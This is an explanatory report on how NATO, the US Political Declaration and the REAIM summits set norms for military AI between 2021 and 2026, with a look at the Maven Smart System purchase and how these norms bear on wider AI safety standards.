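# Allied Coordination on Military AI Norms and Its Bearing on Wider AI Safety Standards

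## What military AI norms are and where they are made

Military AI norms are shared standards of conduct for states that develop artificial intelligence for their armed forces or use it in war. No treaty deals specifically with military AI. The norms are set out in political texts that the United States, its allies and a wider circle of like-minded states began to write in 2021. NATO adopted the first, and a US-led declaration and three international summits followed. Meanwhile, UN talks that had begun earlier dealt with weapons that choose their own targets. China and Russia take part in the UN talks but have mostly not endorsed the texts that began among the allies.

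### What armed forces use AI for

Military AI covers more than weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, uses "AI" as a catch-all for techniques that let machines handle problems once left to human thought, such as interpreting a camera image or processing language. When the UN Secretary-General asked governments for their views on military AI, they named uses as varied as peacekeeping, training simulations and cyber defence.

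Logistics is the least controversial military use of AI. The US Air Force, for example, uses software to forecast when aircraft parts will fail, so crews can replace them first. In intelligence analysis, the best-known case is Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense started in 2017 to identify vehicles and other objects in drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. NATO bought a system developed from it, the Maven Smart System, in 2025. Cyber units use AI to find software flaws to repair or exploit. In a contest that the US military research agency DARPA concluded in August 2025, AI systems found and patched flaws in widely used open-source programs without human help.

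Decision-support systems, software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a human commander, are closer to the use of force. Israel's military has used one, known as the Gospel, to propose buildings to strike in Gaza. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, cites reports linking military AI to serious civilian harm in Gaza and in US operations in Iran. With these systems the commander still makes the decision, but perhaps with very little time to think about it. Governments told the Secretary-General that they were worried about this shortening of targeting decisions.

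An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Stop Killer Robots lists Ukraine as a place where armed forces now deploy such weapons. How common they are depends on what one counts. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) lists Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and civil wars in Africa, but seems to include armed drones in general, many of which a human pilot steers to the target. A lower estimate, which fits the definition better, comes from activists themselves, who say that drones able to strike independently have appeared only in select instances (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

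That definition took years of argument. Bruun and colleagues recount that China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted the UN talks to cover only "lethal" autonomous weapons. Most states wanted to drop the word, since lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon and the qualifier might exempt systems that only injure people or destroy objects. States also disagreed over whether a weapon must identify, select and engage targets by itself to qualify. India, Japan and Singapore said it must, because a looser test could cover guided missiles. The United Kingdom, Switzerland and others replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" would narrow the talks too far. Neither dispute divided states along alliance lines. The United States sided with China and Russia on the first, and Japan and the United Kingdom took opposite sides on the second.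 In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

### Norms, treaties and confidence-building measures

A norm is a shared standard of proper conduct for states, whether or not it is law. A treaty is a written agreement that legally binds its parties, usually after each has ratified it at home. Soft law consists of written commitments that bind governments politically but not legally. A state that breaks one may damage its reputation. Nearly all the allied texts on military AI are soft law.

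These norms operate alongside existing law. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, already obliges every army to distinguish civilians from combatants, whatever software it uses. By 2019 the states in the UN talks had agreed by consensus that this law applies to autonomous weapons, and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The boundary between law and norm is disputed. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross hold that existing law implicitly requires human control and judgment over such weapons. The United States regards control and judgment as useful guidance on how to comply with the law, but denies that they are legal requirements in their own right. A state could therefore accept the phrase "human control and judgment" without accepting any legal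 obligation, new or existing, to exercise them.

People often confuse norms with technical standards and confidence-building measures. A technical standard specifies how to build or test a product; NATO's common rifle cartridge, for example, lets allied soldiers share ammunition. A confidence-building measure, such as the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, lowers the risk of misreading a rival through notification, information exchange or similar steps. Suppose states want officers to stay answerable for strikes that software has recommended. A rule that a named commander must answer for each strike would be a norm, a required format for the software's logs would be a technical standard, and telling a rival how one's own chain of approval works would be a confidence-building measure. One document can contain more than one of these. The 2026 summit text, as Dawn's *US, China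 opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports, contains both an affirmation of human responsibility over AI-powered weapons and a promise to share information on national oversight "where consistent with national security".

An effort is minilateral if a chosen group of states pursues it, rather than all states. A bloc is a group of states that coordinate their rules and technology with one another, and against or apart from rivals. Every bloc is minilateral, but a minilateral text that any government may join need not produce a bloc.

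### The forums and how they decide

NATO, the alliance of 32 North American and European states, decides by consensus. In October 2021, it adopted principles for the responsible use of AI, including lawfulness and accountability. The principles apply only to its members.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a US-led text from 2023. Governments join by endorsing it, without a vote, and the commitments they make are political.

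REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started for officials, company representatives, academics and campaigners. Each summit has closed with a non-binding document that governments may endorse. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), from the latest summit, lists 45 states, up from the 35 that signed at the summit itself. Of the 45, 24 belong to NATO, but it would be hard to call the group a bloc, because the rest include Pakistan, Kenya, Singapore and Switzerland, while the United States, Poland and the three Baltic states are missing.

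The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty with 128 parties, restricts or prohibits particular weapons through separate protocols. An expert group under the CCW has led the talks on autonomous weapons since 2017. The parties decide by consensus, so, according to ABC News, any single country can block an agreement.

Each member state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, and a majority passes a resolution, but resolutions of this kind are not binding. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on drafts before the full Assembly does. Austria has led a yearly resolution on autonomous weapons since 2023, and the Netherlands and South Korea have led one on military AI more broadly since 2024. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, argues that the Netherlands and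 South Korea, which also sponsor REAIM, use the Assembly to bring the summits' ideas to more states. It rejects some observers' view that the broader resolution competes with REAIM. The 2025 military AI resolution provided for a three-day exchange on the subject in Geneva, open to all member states. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, count the resulting discussions as a new forum.

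These rules partly explain the results. The CCW could produce binding law that includes the major military powers, but only if all of them consent. The Assembly can act over their objections, but it can only adopt recommendations. Summits and declarations avoid the veto because unwilling states can decline to sign, but this leaves out the states whose restraint the signatories may most want. Some contributors to the Secretary-General's 2025 report found the initiatives outside the UN useful but warned that they risk fragmenting the field and undermining more inclusive efforts.

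### Timeline, 2021 to 2026

Bruun and colleagues document most of the UN and civilian events up to the end of 2025, and RSIS covers the three REAIM summits. The civilian AI summits appear here because they overlap with the military ones in time and membership.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | NATO adopts its first AI strategy, with principles of responsible use |
| February 2023 | First REAIM summit, The Hague: more than 50 countries, the United States and China among them, endorse a "Call to Action"; Washington presents a first version of the Political Declaration |
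| October 2023 | China publishes its Global AI Governance Initiative |
| 1–2 November 2023 | The United Kingdom hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, on civilian AI |
| 9 November 2023 | The US State Department issues the Political Declaration in its current form |
| November 2023 | CCW parties give their expert group until 2026 to draft elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons |
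| December 2023 | The General Assembly adopts its first resolution on autonomous weapons |
| July 2024 | NATO revises its AI strategy |
| September 2024 | Second REAIM summit, Seoul: more than 60 countries endorse a "Blueprint for Action", the United States among them but not China |
| December 2024 | The General Assembly adopts its first resolution on military AI |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris, on civilian AI: China signs the declaration, the United States and the United Kingdom do not |
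| May 2025 | The UN holds its first mandated meeting on autonomous weapons in New York |
| June 2025 | The Secretary-General publishes the first UN report on military AI |
| September 2025 | An independent commission that the first REAIM summit set up publishes its recommendations |
| December 2025 | The General Assembly adopts its second military AI resolution, with the United States voting against |
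| February 2026 | Third REAIM summit, A Coruña: neither the United States nor China endorses "Pathways to Action" |
| June 2026 | States hold informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva |
| 4 September 2026 | The CCW expert group adopts its final report by consensus |
| 30 October 2026 | The First Committee adopts a third military AI resolution |
| 21 November 2026 | The CCW review conference in Geneva extends talks on autonomous weapons to 2028 without a commitment to binding rules |

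The October 2026 resolution adds a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), an article on the South Korean government's website. The dialogue may eventually give military AI as a whole a standing process like the one autonomous weapons have had for years.

### If allies agree first, do rivals follow?

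This activity rests on a bet that norms agreed first among allies will later spread to rivals. A group of friendly states can agree on a text in months, whereas the CCW has discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. If the early text becomes the usual standard for a responsible army, rivals may adopt it to protect their standing or because they see it as in their interest. They may instead see it as a hostile group's rules and write their own, in which case the early agreement will have helped divide states into camps. The text may also change little, because armed forces buy and use what they judge they need, regardless of what their foreign ministries have signed.

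Signatures alone are not enough to tell these outcomes apart, for rivals or for allies. A state may sign a text without changing how its forces behave, or change their behavior without endorsing the text. It has also become less clear which state is leading. The United States launched the Political Declaration in 2023, but by early 2026 it had voted against the UN resolution on military AI and declined to endorse the REAIM text. Rivals deciding whether to follow the allies now face allies who disagree with one another.

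People concerned with the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have reasons to watch the outcome. Many of the same governments and some of the same firms are involved in both areas. South Korea hosted a civilian AI summit in May 2024 and a REAIM summit four months later. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Khotcholava (2026), in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, argues that companies' design choices shape military AI long before anyone deploys it. The competitive pressure is also similar, since a state or company that accepts limits may fear losing ground to one that does not. The United Nations press release *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, on the 2024 committee votes, lists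 an arms race and miscalculation among the dangers that states wanted to address. Governments that cannot keep to modest, voluntary rules about weapons under that pressure might also struggle with rules about frontier models, although the two problems differ enough that this inference needs testing. The UN treats them separately, and the scientific panel and global dialogue on AI that the General Assembly established in 2025 may deal only with non-military uses.

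## NATO's AI principles and how they are put into practice

NATO's AI strategy was the first allied text on military AI, and the governments behind it also buy and operate AI together. Defence ministers agreed it on 21 October 2021 (NATO, 2021). They released only a summary, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out, but it contains all six Principles of Responsible Use. Ministers wanted to set an example of responsible conduct, speed up the adoption of AI, protect allied technology and guard against hostile uses of AI.

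### What the six principles require

Paganini (2021), in *NATO releases its first strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, reprinted the full wording. Under the lawfulness principle, allies develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, "as applicable". The qualifier matters because allies have not all joined the same treaties. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, for instance, obliges its parties to review whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, but the United States and Turkey have not ratified it. All EU members have, according to the German government's answer to a parliamentary question, *Einsatz von KI-gestützten Zielsystemen im militärischen Kontext und völkerrechtliche Implikationen* (2026), but neither the UN nor the EU has a mechanism for a final legal check on AI-supported targeting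 systems. The principle also leaves open what the law requires. This uncertainty helped prompt states to write principles, according to *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (2025), a policy note from HCSS, a research centre in The Hague.

NATO's principle of responsibility and accountability calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and "clear human responsibility", so a person must be answerable for what an AI system does. The principle does not require a person to approve each strike, and it does not specify whether the developer, the operator or the commander is answerable.

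NATO's explainability and traceability principle requires AI to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with checks by NATO, national authorities or both. Nobody can yet fully explain why a large neural network labelled a particular shape a tank. An ally could still argue that it meets the principle by documenting the training data, the tests and each output, while a stricter ally could insist that the operator be able to see what in the image led to the label.

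Reliability is the easiest of the six principles to test. Each application needs "explicit, well-defined use cases", and its users must test its safety, security and robustness within those uses for as long as it is in service. The principle implies new tests after every software update but sets no pass mark.

Governability concerns how people and machines work together. Users must be able to notice and prevent unintended effects, and to step in when a system misbehaves, for example by disengaging or deactivating it. Allies must therefore have the means to switch a system off, but the text does not specify when they must do so. An off switch also helps most when the fault is visible. A drone that veers off course is easy to spot, but a wrong target recommendation may look just like a correct one.

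The last principle, bias mitigation, requires "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias in applications and data sets. It includes no measure of bias. Because it covers only unintended bias, it would not apply to a deliberate rule that treats all men of fighting age as likely combatants, although humanitarian law could still forbid attacks based on such a rule.

Some of this vagueness is unavoidable in a text that covers every kind of military AI. HCSS's *Policy Implications of the Military AI Responsibility Contextualization Framework* (2025) treats the principles as a general framework that applies differently in different settings, such as operations at sea and in space.

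Much of the wording of NATO's principles comes from the five that the US Defense Department adopted in February 2020 on the advice of its Defense Innovation Board: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The phrase about judgment and care, the well-defined uses and the power to disengage or deactivate all come from that text. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) calls the two approaches "relatively similar". NATO's clearest addition is lawfulness. According to *A Review of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and its Applications* (2023), the Pentagon's principles build on an existing framework that includes the US Constitution and the law of war. NATO's members, then 30 countries with separate legal systems, had no common constitution, so the alliance probably needed to state the requirement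 explicitly. US policy has since changed, but the wording remains in force at NATO.

### The Review Board and the missing standard

In October 2022 defence ministers agreed to create a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, with one nominee from each member state. According to the Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*, Nikos Loutas, NATO's head of data and AI policy, said the board's purpose was to ensure that the principles were not just theoretical. *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2026) argues that NATO had struggled for credibility with private firms and used principles of responsible use to present itself to them as an ethical, trustworthy customer.

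The board has little power over governments. Under the founding document that NATO published, member states "may choose" to use the board's tools, while project leaders in NATO's own headquarters and agencies must periodically assess their own compliance with the principles. The board's listed functions do not include inspecting anyone's system, and they come with a warning that its output must not "raise unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. Members of the AfD, a German opposition party, nevertheless described the board's standards as binding on member states in questions answered by the German government's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026).

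When ministers created the board, NATO announced that its first task would be to develop a certification standard for responsible AI. This was to be a process standard, which certifies how a team works, such as whether it checks its data or records its tests, rather than how well the finished product performs. The board began work on 7 February 2023, and NATO (2023) expected the standard to be finished by the end of that year. The standard was to turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances".

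There is no public sign that the board finished its certification standard. NATO has not published one or announced that any system has passed one. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a NATO adviser's May 2024 presentation of the alliance's AI policies, includes the board in its list of milestones but no certification standard. Two months later, NATO's revised strategy still described a baseline of good practice in testing and certification as something to develop. A version may exist inside the alliance, but an unpublished standard cannot build public trust, which was one of the board's stated aims, and outsiders cannot adopt it.

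### Toolkits, planning targets and the 2024 revision

Toolkits are further along, at least in the United States. Tradewind AI's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, on a Pentagon-backed procurement site, takes a project team through questions for each stage of development. The team should settle the questions labelled "GATE" before moving to the next stage. CSIAC's *The DoDs Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024) lists tools that help with the answers, including data cards, which record where training data came from; model cards, which record a model's limits; and a list of common failures. According to the trade outlet Breaking Defense, the Pentagon's director for responsible AI, Matthew K. Johnson, said in late 2024 that versions for foreign allies were out or in preparation. But the toolkit is a form of self-evaluation, so whether it catches mistakes depends on how carefully the team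 answers the questions.

In the AI strategy it revised in July 2024, NATO keeps the six principles and promises more standards, assessment templates and review processes, along with an alliance-wide network for testing AI. The network would use test centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups. NATO also commits to learning what "public and private AI safety bodies" can offer, which could bring civilian safety testing into military practice.

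The revision also commits allies to "measurable steps" on AI through the NATO Defence Planning Process. Over a cycle that normally lasts four years, NATO assigns each member targets for the forces and equipment it should provide, then reviews its progress. This process puts more regular pressure on governments than any other instrument in the strategy. However, the published commitment is to integrate AI into allied capabilities, so a government misses it by adopting too little AI. There is no comparable measure of whether a government has tested its AI well enough.

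NATO's revised strategy also distinguishes narrow AI, built for specific tasks, from "frontier or foundation AI models", which can do many complex ones, and calls it vital to use the new technologies as soon as possible wherever they apply. This makes the reliability principle harder to follow. Staff at a headquarters might use the same language model to summarise reports and to compare possible targets, but good results in summarising are weak evidence that it will compare targets reliably. To keep to the principle, NATO would have to test each use separately or block untested uses, and the published strategy does not specify which.

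### One tool in two armies

Suppose two allies buy the same software to mark armoured vehicles in drone video for an analyst to check. NATO has published no template for this case, but its principles imply roughly the following division of labour.

| Principle | What the two armies could share | What each decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | A file for military lawyers on what the tool detects and how it fails | Whether its legal review clears the tool, and for which missions |
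| Responsibility and accountability | A log entry naming the person who accepted or rejected each detection | That person's rank, and whether a second person must confirm |
| Explainability and traceability | A record of the training data, plus the software version, image and confidence score for each detection | How long to keep the records, and whether the other ally may read them |
| Reliability | A common set of test images, results by terrain and weather, and new tests after each update | The error rate it will accept |
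| Governability | A rehearsed way to disconnect the tool while the drone keeps flying and sending video | Who may order the disconnection, and when |
| Bias mitigation | A comparison of errors across regions and types of vehicle, civilian ones included | Which differences are serious enough to delay use |

Some decisions have to stay national because a tool with the same error rates can produce very different shares of false alerts in different places. Imagine that in the shared tests the tool finds 95 of every 100 armoured vehicles and mistakes 2 of every 100 tractors for one. Over farmland with 20 armoured vehicles and 1,000 tractors, it would produce 19 correct alerts and 20 false ones. Over empty steppe with 20 armoured vehicles and 50 tractors, it would produce 19 correct alerts and one false one. An army operating over the farmland might reasonably bar the tool from targeting or require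 a second analyst, while an army on the steppe might use it as it is. A common pass mark would be too lax for the first army or needlessly strict for the second.

Each ally also decides how much autonomy to allow, so one might connect the software to a munition that attacks without further human action, and the other might refuse. The AfD members asked how Germany would stop technical alignment with American or British standards from undermining national limits such as its ban on fully autonomous attacks. The German government replied that NATO's principles keep legal and ethical requirements in line with technical possibilities and guide all partners. But the six principles do not ban fully autonomous attacks, so Germany's limit depends on German policy. NATO later adopted a plan for autonomous systems that calls for "clear pathways" to field them in accordance with the principles and international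 law.

### The Maven purchase

NATO's largest public test of the principles is the Maven Smart System, which it bought for Allied Command Operations, the command responsible for its military operations. The software, from the US company Palantir, combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors into one picture of the battlefield. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the announcement by NATO's technology agency, NCIA, dates the deal to 25 March 2025 and mentions large language models. It lists targeting and faster decision-making among the system's uses, so the principles of governability and human responsibility apply directly.

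NATO's purchase of Maven from Palantir took six months from the first statement of requirements. *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (Rozouvan, 2025) reported that the allies agreed to buy the software without a competition, and that a NATO representative described it as already proven in nine member countries. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025) called the speed "insane by defence standards", since buying, certifying and deploying military software usually takes years. NATO planned to demonstrate Maven at its 2025 interoperability exercise but, for technical reasons, not to test it officially there.

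According to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), the system went through trials in several exercises over the next year, met all the command's requirements by 22 June 2026, and received full security accreditation for NATO's classified network. Neither this account nor the purchase announcement mentions the six principles or the Review Board. Security accreditation concerns whether a system protects classified information, so it does not establish how often the system's recommendations are wrong or whether errors are more common for some people or places.

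No public record shows that the principles shaped NATO's purchase of Maven. Such a record could be a published self-assessment, a requirement in the contract or a summary of test results for each use. In 2021 the allies pledged to carry out appropriate risk or impact assessments before deploying AI. They may have done one for Maven in secret, and they have good reasons for secrecy because the targeting software is classified. Still, NATO could confirm that an assessment took place without revealing its contents.

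Some features of Maven support NATO's AI principles even if they were built for other reasons. In AFCEA's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, head of AI in the team that runs Maven at NATO, explains that a country can supply an image on condition that nobody use it for targeting. A tag in the image's data then keeps it out of the targeting process, so staff cannot use it there by mistake. This is a working control that supports governability and traceability. Lubecke presents it as a way to protect each country's authority over its data, which suggests that the allies' concern for sovereignty may have done more to produce it than the 2021 principles did.

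Users have also built just under 50 applications on the platform, according to Colonel Arnel David, the team's director, in AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). He expects hundreds of people to be building more by the end of the year. If each application is a new use case, the reliability principle calls for testing each one, but NATO has not said publicly who does the testing.

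NATO's governability principle concerns the user's power to stop a misbehaving system, but European governments worry that the supplier or Washington might shut down a system that works. Gray (2026), in *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*, reported assurances from Palantir executive Louis Mosley that neither the company nor the US government could switch Maven off. The assurances followed restrictions on a SpaceX satellite service that had hampered Ukrainian forces. David says that NATO hosts the software on its own servers and controls all updates. That reduces the danger of a sudden shutdown, although a customer may still depend on a single company for improvements.

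Several allies have made their own decisions about which military AI systems to use and on what terms. Germany's cyber command ruled out buying Maven for now, and Prothom Alo's *German military evaluating 30 AI tool for introduction from 2027* describes a search among mostly German alternatives. France has tested its own system, Arcadia. The Netherlands continues to use Palantir software while it develops a European replacement, whose operational basis should be ready by mid-2028. Until then, the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Tweesporenbeleid 'AI-Decision Support Systems'* sets three safeguards: only security-screened Dutch nationals may work on the system, all data stay under Dutch control in a private cloud, and access is limited to metadata. The ministry's conditions are more specific than anything in NATO's principles.

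### Why allies share test standards and rivals do not

Allies have a practical reason to do more than the principles require. In a joint operation, one country's drone may film a vehicle, another country's software may identify it, and a third country's artillery may fire on it. The officer who orders the shot is responsible for it but cannot examine the software. The officer can use a test report in a familiar form, a log that investigators from all three countries can read, and data marked with any national restrictions. For AI, interoperability (the ability of different countries' forces and systems to work together) therefore depends on comparable evidence as well as matching cables and file formats.

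Shared tests also save work. If each of NATO's 32 members had its own target-recognition tool and every other member tested it, the alliance would need 992 evaluations. If members accepted each other's results, 32 would be enough. Armies would still run some checks of their own, but they would avoid much of the repeated work. A company could likewise prepare one set of evidence for many customers.

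Buying the same product is another route to interoperability, and so far NATO has made more visible progress that way. Lubecke contrasts Maven's pace with the "incremental, really hard progress" of an effort, which grew out of the war in Afghanistan, to link allied networks. A common platform lets staffs share an operational picture even if nobody has agreed how to measure the platform's errors. The reluctance of France and Germany may help advance common standards, because if Arcadia and a German system have to exchange targeting data with Maven, the allies will need common formats and, preferably, common tests.

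None of this gives China or Russia a reason to join in. Their forces do not pass targets to NATO's, so they lose nothing if their logs and test reports are incompatible. NATO also has reason to withhold the most useful evidence. A report that a detector fails in snow or under a certain kind of camouflage would help allies use it safely, but it would also help an enemy defeat it. The 2021 strategy warns that adversaries will try to exploit defects in allied AI, and the Review Board's founding document presents more reliable systems as an advantage over "strategic competitors". Partners such as Japan or Australia have a reason to adopt NATO's tests because they expect to operate alongside its forces. Rivals would need a different reason, such as a shared fear of accidents or concern for their reputation.

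## The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Two texts introduced at the first REAIM summit, held in The Hague over two days in February 2023, brought ideas like NATO's to governments outside the alliance. The Dutch and South Korean hosts gathered support for a Call to Action addressed to governments, companies and researchers. The United States presented the first version of its Political Declaration, which is for states only. The Declaration was more practical from the start because it listed things an armed force should do. REAIM did not produce a comparable list until its third summit, and by then the United States had stopped endorsing REAIM's texts.

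### What the ten measures require

US officials and their allies revised the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* during 2023 and published the final version in November. It contains ten measures that states "should" implement and six follow-up commitments on what endorsing states "will" do. Shawn Steene, a US Defense Department adviser who helped develop the text, and Chris Jenks, a law professor who advises the US Army, explain each measure in a paper also titled *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023). They stress that the Declaration creates no new legal obligations. They also give "military AI capabilities" a wide meaning, from weapons and decision-support systems to payroll and promotions. Perhaps because of this range, some form of the word "appropriate"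 occurs in six of the ten measures. No single level of testing would suit both a payroll program and a missile defence system, but the word also leaves each state to judge its own effort.

The first measure is that armed forces should adopt the other nine. States should also take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" to ensure that their use of military AI is consistent with their obligations under international law. Because legal reviews are only an example, a government that holds none could point to other steps, such as the two that Steene and Jenks mention, training in the law of armed conflict and channels for reporting violations. States should also consider how AI might improve the protection of civilians, an aim that NATO's six principles do not include.

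Under the Declaration, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications". The Declaration does not define the phrase, and its only example is "such weapon systems". The text mentions no weapon systems before that, so the words are probably left over from a draft. Software that recommends targets would seem to qualify, but a defence ministry could classify it as an analyst's tool and leave its oversight to junior staff. Steene and Jenks offer a US directive on autonomous weapons as a model. Under that directive, senior officials review most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The Declaration's oversight measure does not extend past deployment, after which the measures on law, care and training apply to a system's use.

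The Declaration says each capability should have "explicit, well-defined uses", and states should test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. These requirements resemble NATO's reliability principle. The Declaration adds that states should monitor systems that keep learning after delivery, or use similar processes, to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. For example, a patrol drone might adjust its routes from experience but have a built-in rule against crossing a border. A test at delivery would show only that the drone followed the rule at that time, so the army would have to keep checking.

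The Declaration says training should reach the people who approve the use of AI as well as those who operate it, partly to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much and accept its recommendations without thinking. A separate measure calls for "appropriate care" from all relevant personnel, including developers. The measure on unintended bias closely follows Pentagon and NATO wording. Steene and Jenks defend the word "unintended" with the example of promotion-screening software, which an army might deliberately set to favour air-defence officers or people with language skills.

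Defence personnel should also be able to audit a system's data sources, design procedures and documentation. Steene and Jenks point out that this gives nobody outside a state's defence establishment a right to see them. The measure can help a ministry question its suppliers, but it gives allies and rivals no means of verification.

The last measure, on safeguards, became looser during 2023. Under the February version, reproduced in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, states should build military AI so that they can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Under the November version, states should have "appropriate safeguards" against failure, such as the ability to disengage a system. There is a reasonable military case for the change, because switching off an air-defence system during a missile attack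 could do more harm than letting it run with a fault, and some failures happen too fast for a person to intervene. Steene and Jenks cite space rockets that monitor themselves and self-destruct automatically if something goes wrong. But under the final text, a state could field a system with no off switch and maintain that its other safeguards were appropriate.

The revision removed the February version's promise to discuss how the practices should apply to exports of military AI, and its line on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. A government that endorses the final text and sells a targeting tool abroad makes no specific commitment about how the buyer will test the tool or train people to use it.

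Under the follow-up commitments, endorsing states will implement the measures, make their support public, release "appropriate information" about implementation, keep meeting, refine the measures and promote them to other governments. The text sets no deadline or format for the information and names no body to receive it. Outsiders can therefore count endorsements easily, but they can learn only what each government chooses to publish about its conduct.

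### Endorsements, meetings and the halt in 2025

US Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the Declaration. Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* put the total at 45 by 13 November, including Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, but not China. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* gave a total of 47 later that month, and *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), by the law firm Akin Gump, gave 54 by March 2024. Fifteen states joined within a few weeks of the announcement but only about seven over the next four months, probably because the United States had already signed up most of the governments that were easy to persuade.

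The State Department hosted the first plenary meeting on 19 and 20 March 2024 in College Park, Maryland, with 161 participants from 60 countries. GovConExec, a US trade publication, counted 46 endorsing states and 14 observers that had not endorsed. The observers were the meeting's best opportunity to add endorsers. Participants planned three working groups. The United States and Bahrain were to chair the group on assurance, the work of showing through testing and other evidence that a system does what it should. Its subjects included the military uses of AI, testing and safeguards. Austria, Canada and Portugal were to chair the other two groups. Austria, which is not in NATO, leads the UN resolution on autonomous weapons and was pressing harder than any other government for binding rules, yet it was also helping to run a voluntary scheme.

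Delegates planned to meet again in 2025 to discuss implementing the Declaration, but that conference does not appear to have taken place. Just Security, a US online journal of law and policy, reports that the process stopped when the administration changed that year. *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, likewise refers to the Declaration's training and support for other countries as work "previously done".

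The Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2025) seems to suggest otherwise. In this December 2025 letter, Dutch ministers told their parliament that the defence ministry was taking part in the Declaration and that such partnerships promoted the exchange of knowledge. The letter does not mention a recent meeting, however. The two accounts can both be right, since the Declaration has no expiry date and the Netherlands can remain an endorsing state after the meetings have ended. Any government can still use the measures, but the part of the arrangement that let governments compare their practices and press one another to improve has lapsed.

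### The Hague: the Call to Action

REAIM began with a motion on military AI that the Dutch parliament passed in 2019. The government responded by holding a summit on 15 and 16 February 2023, which drew about 2,000 people and 80 national delegations. Dutch diplomats had spent about eighteen months consulting governments from every region on the text.

The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023) has 25 points, most of which begin with a verb such as "recognise", "acknowledge" or "invite". Supporters concede that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" what AI will do to warfare. They accept that adopting AI too slowly may bring military disadvantage and that adopting it too early, without enough testing, may cause harm. The nearest thing to a firm commitment is a promise to "work to ensure" that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions. Other points invite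 states to write national strategies and ask companies to share their practices. Many of the points cover the same subjects as NATO's principles, including training, data quality and human oversight, but hardly any specify what a particular official should do.

Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* reported complaints from human rights experts and academics that the statement was not binding and did not deal with AI-guided drones. A Dutch member of parliament, Hammelburg, asked why the government had not sought a political commitment to ban fully autonomous weapons. The foreign and defence ministers answered in *Vragen van het lid Hammelburg (D66) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Hammelburg, Hoekstra and Ollongren, 2023) that they had chosen a broad and inclusive approach to raise the subject on the international agenda and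 contribute to stronger regulation later. They still wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that forces cannot use lawfully, but preferred to negotiate it in the CCW, to which all the major military powers belong.

The hosts therefore sought broad support, and for the moment they got it. Courthouse News reported that 60 countries joined on the day and that about 20 other attending states had yet to sign. The ministers told Hammelburg in April that nearly 60 had joined, and a letter to parliament in June gave the number as more than 50. Israel declined to join, Ynet (2023) reported. TechSpot's *Over 60 nations agree to address concerns over AI* adds that Russia was not invited and that Ukraine did not attend.

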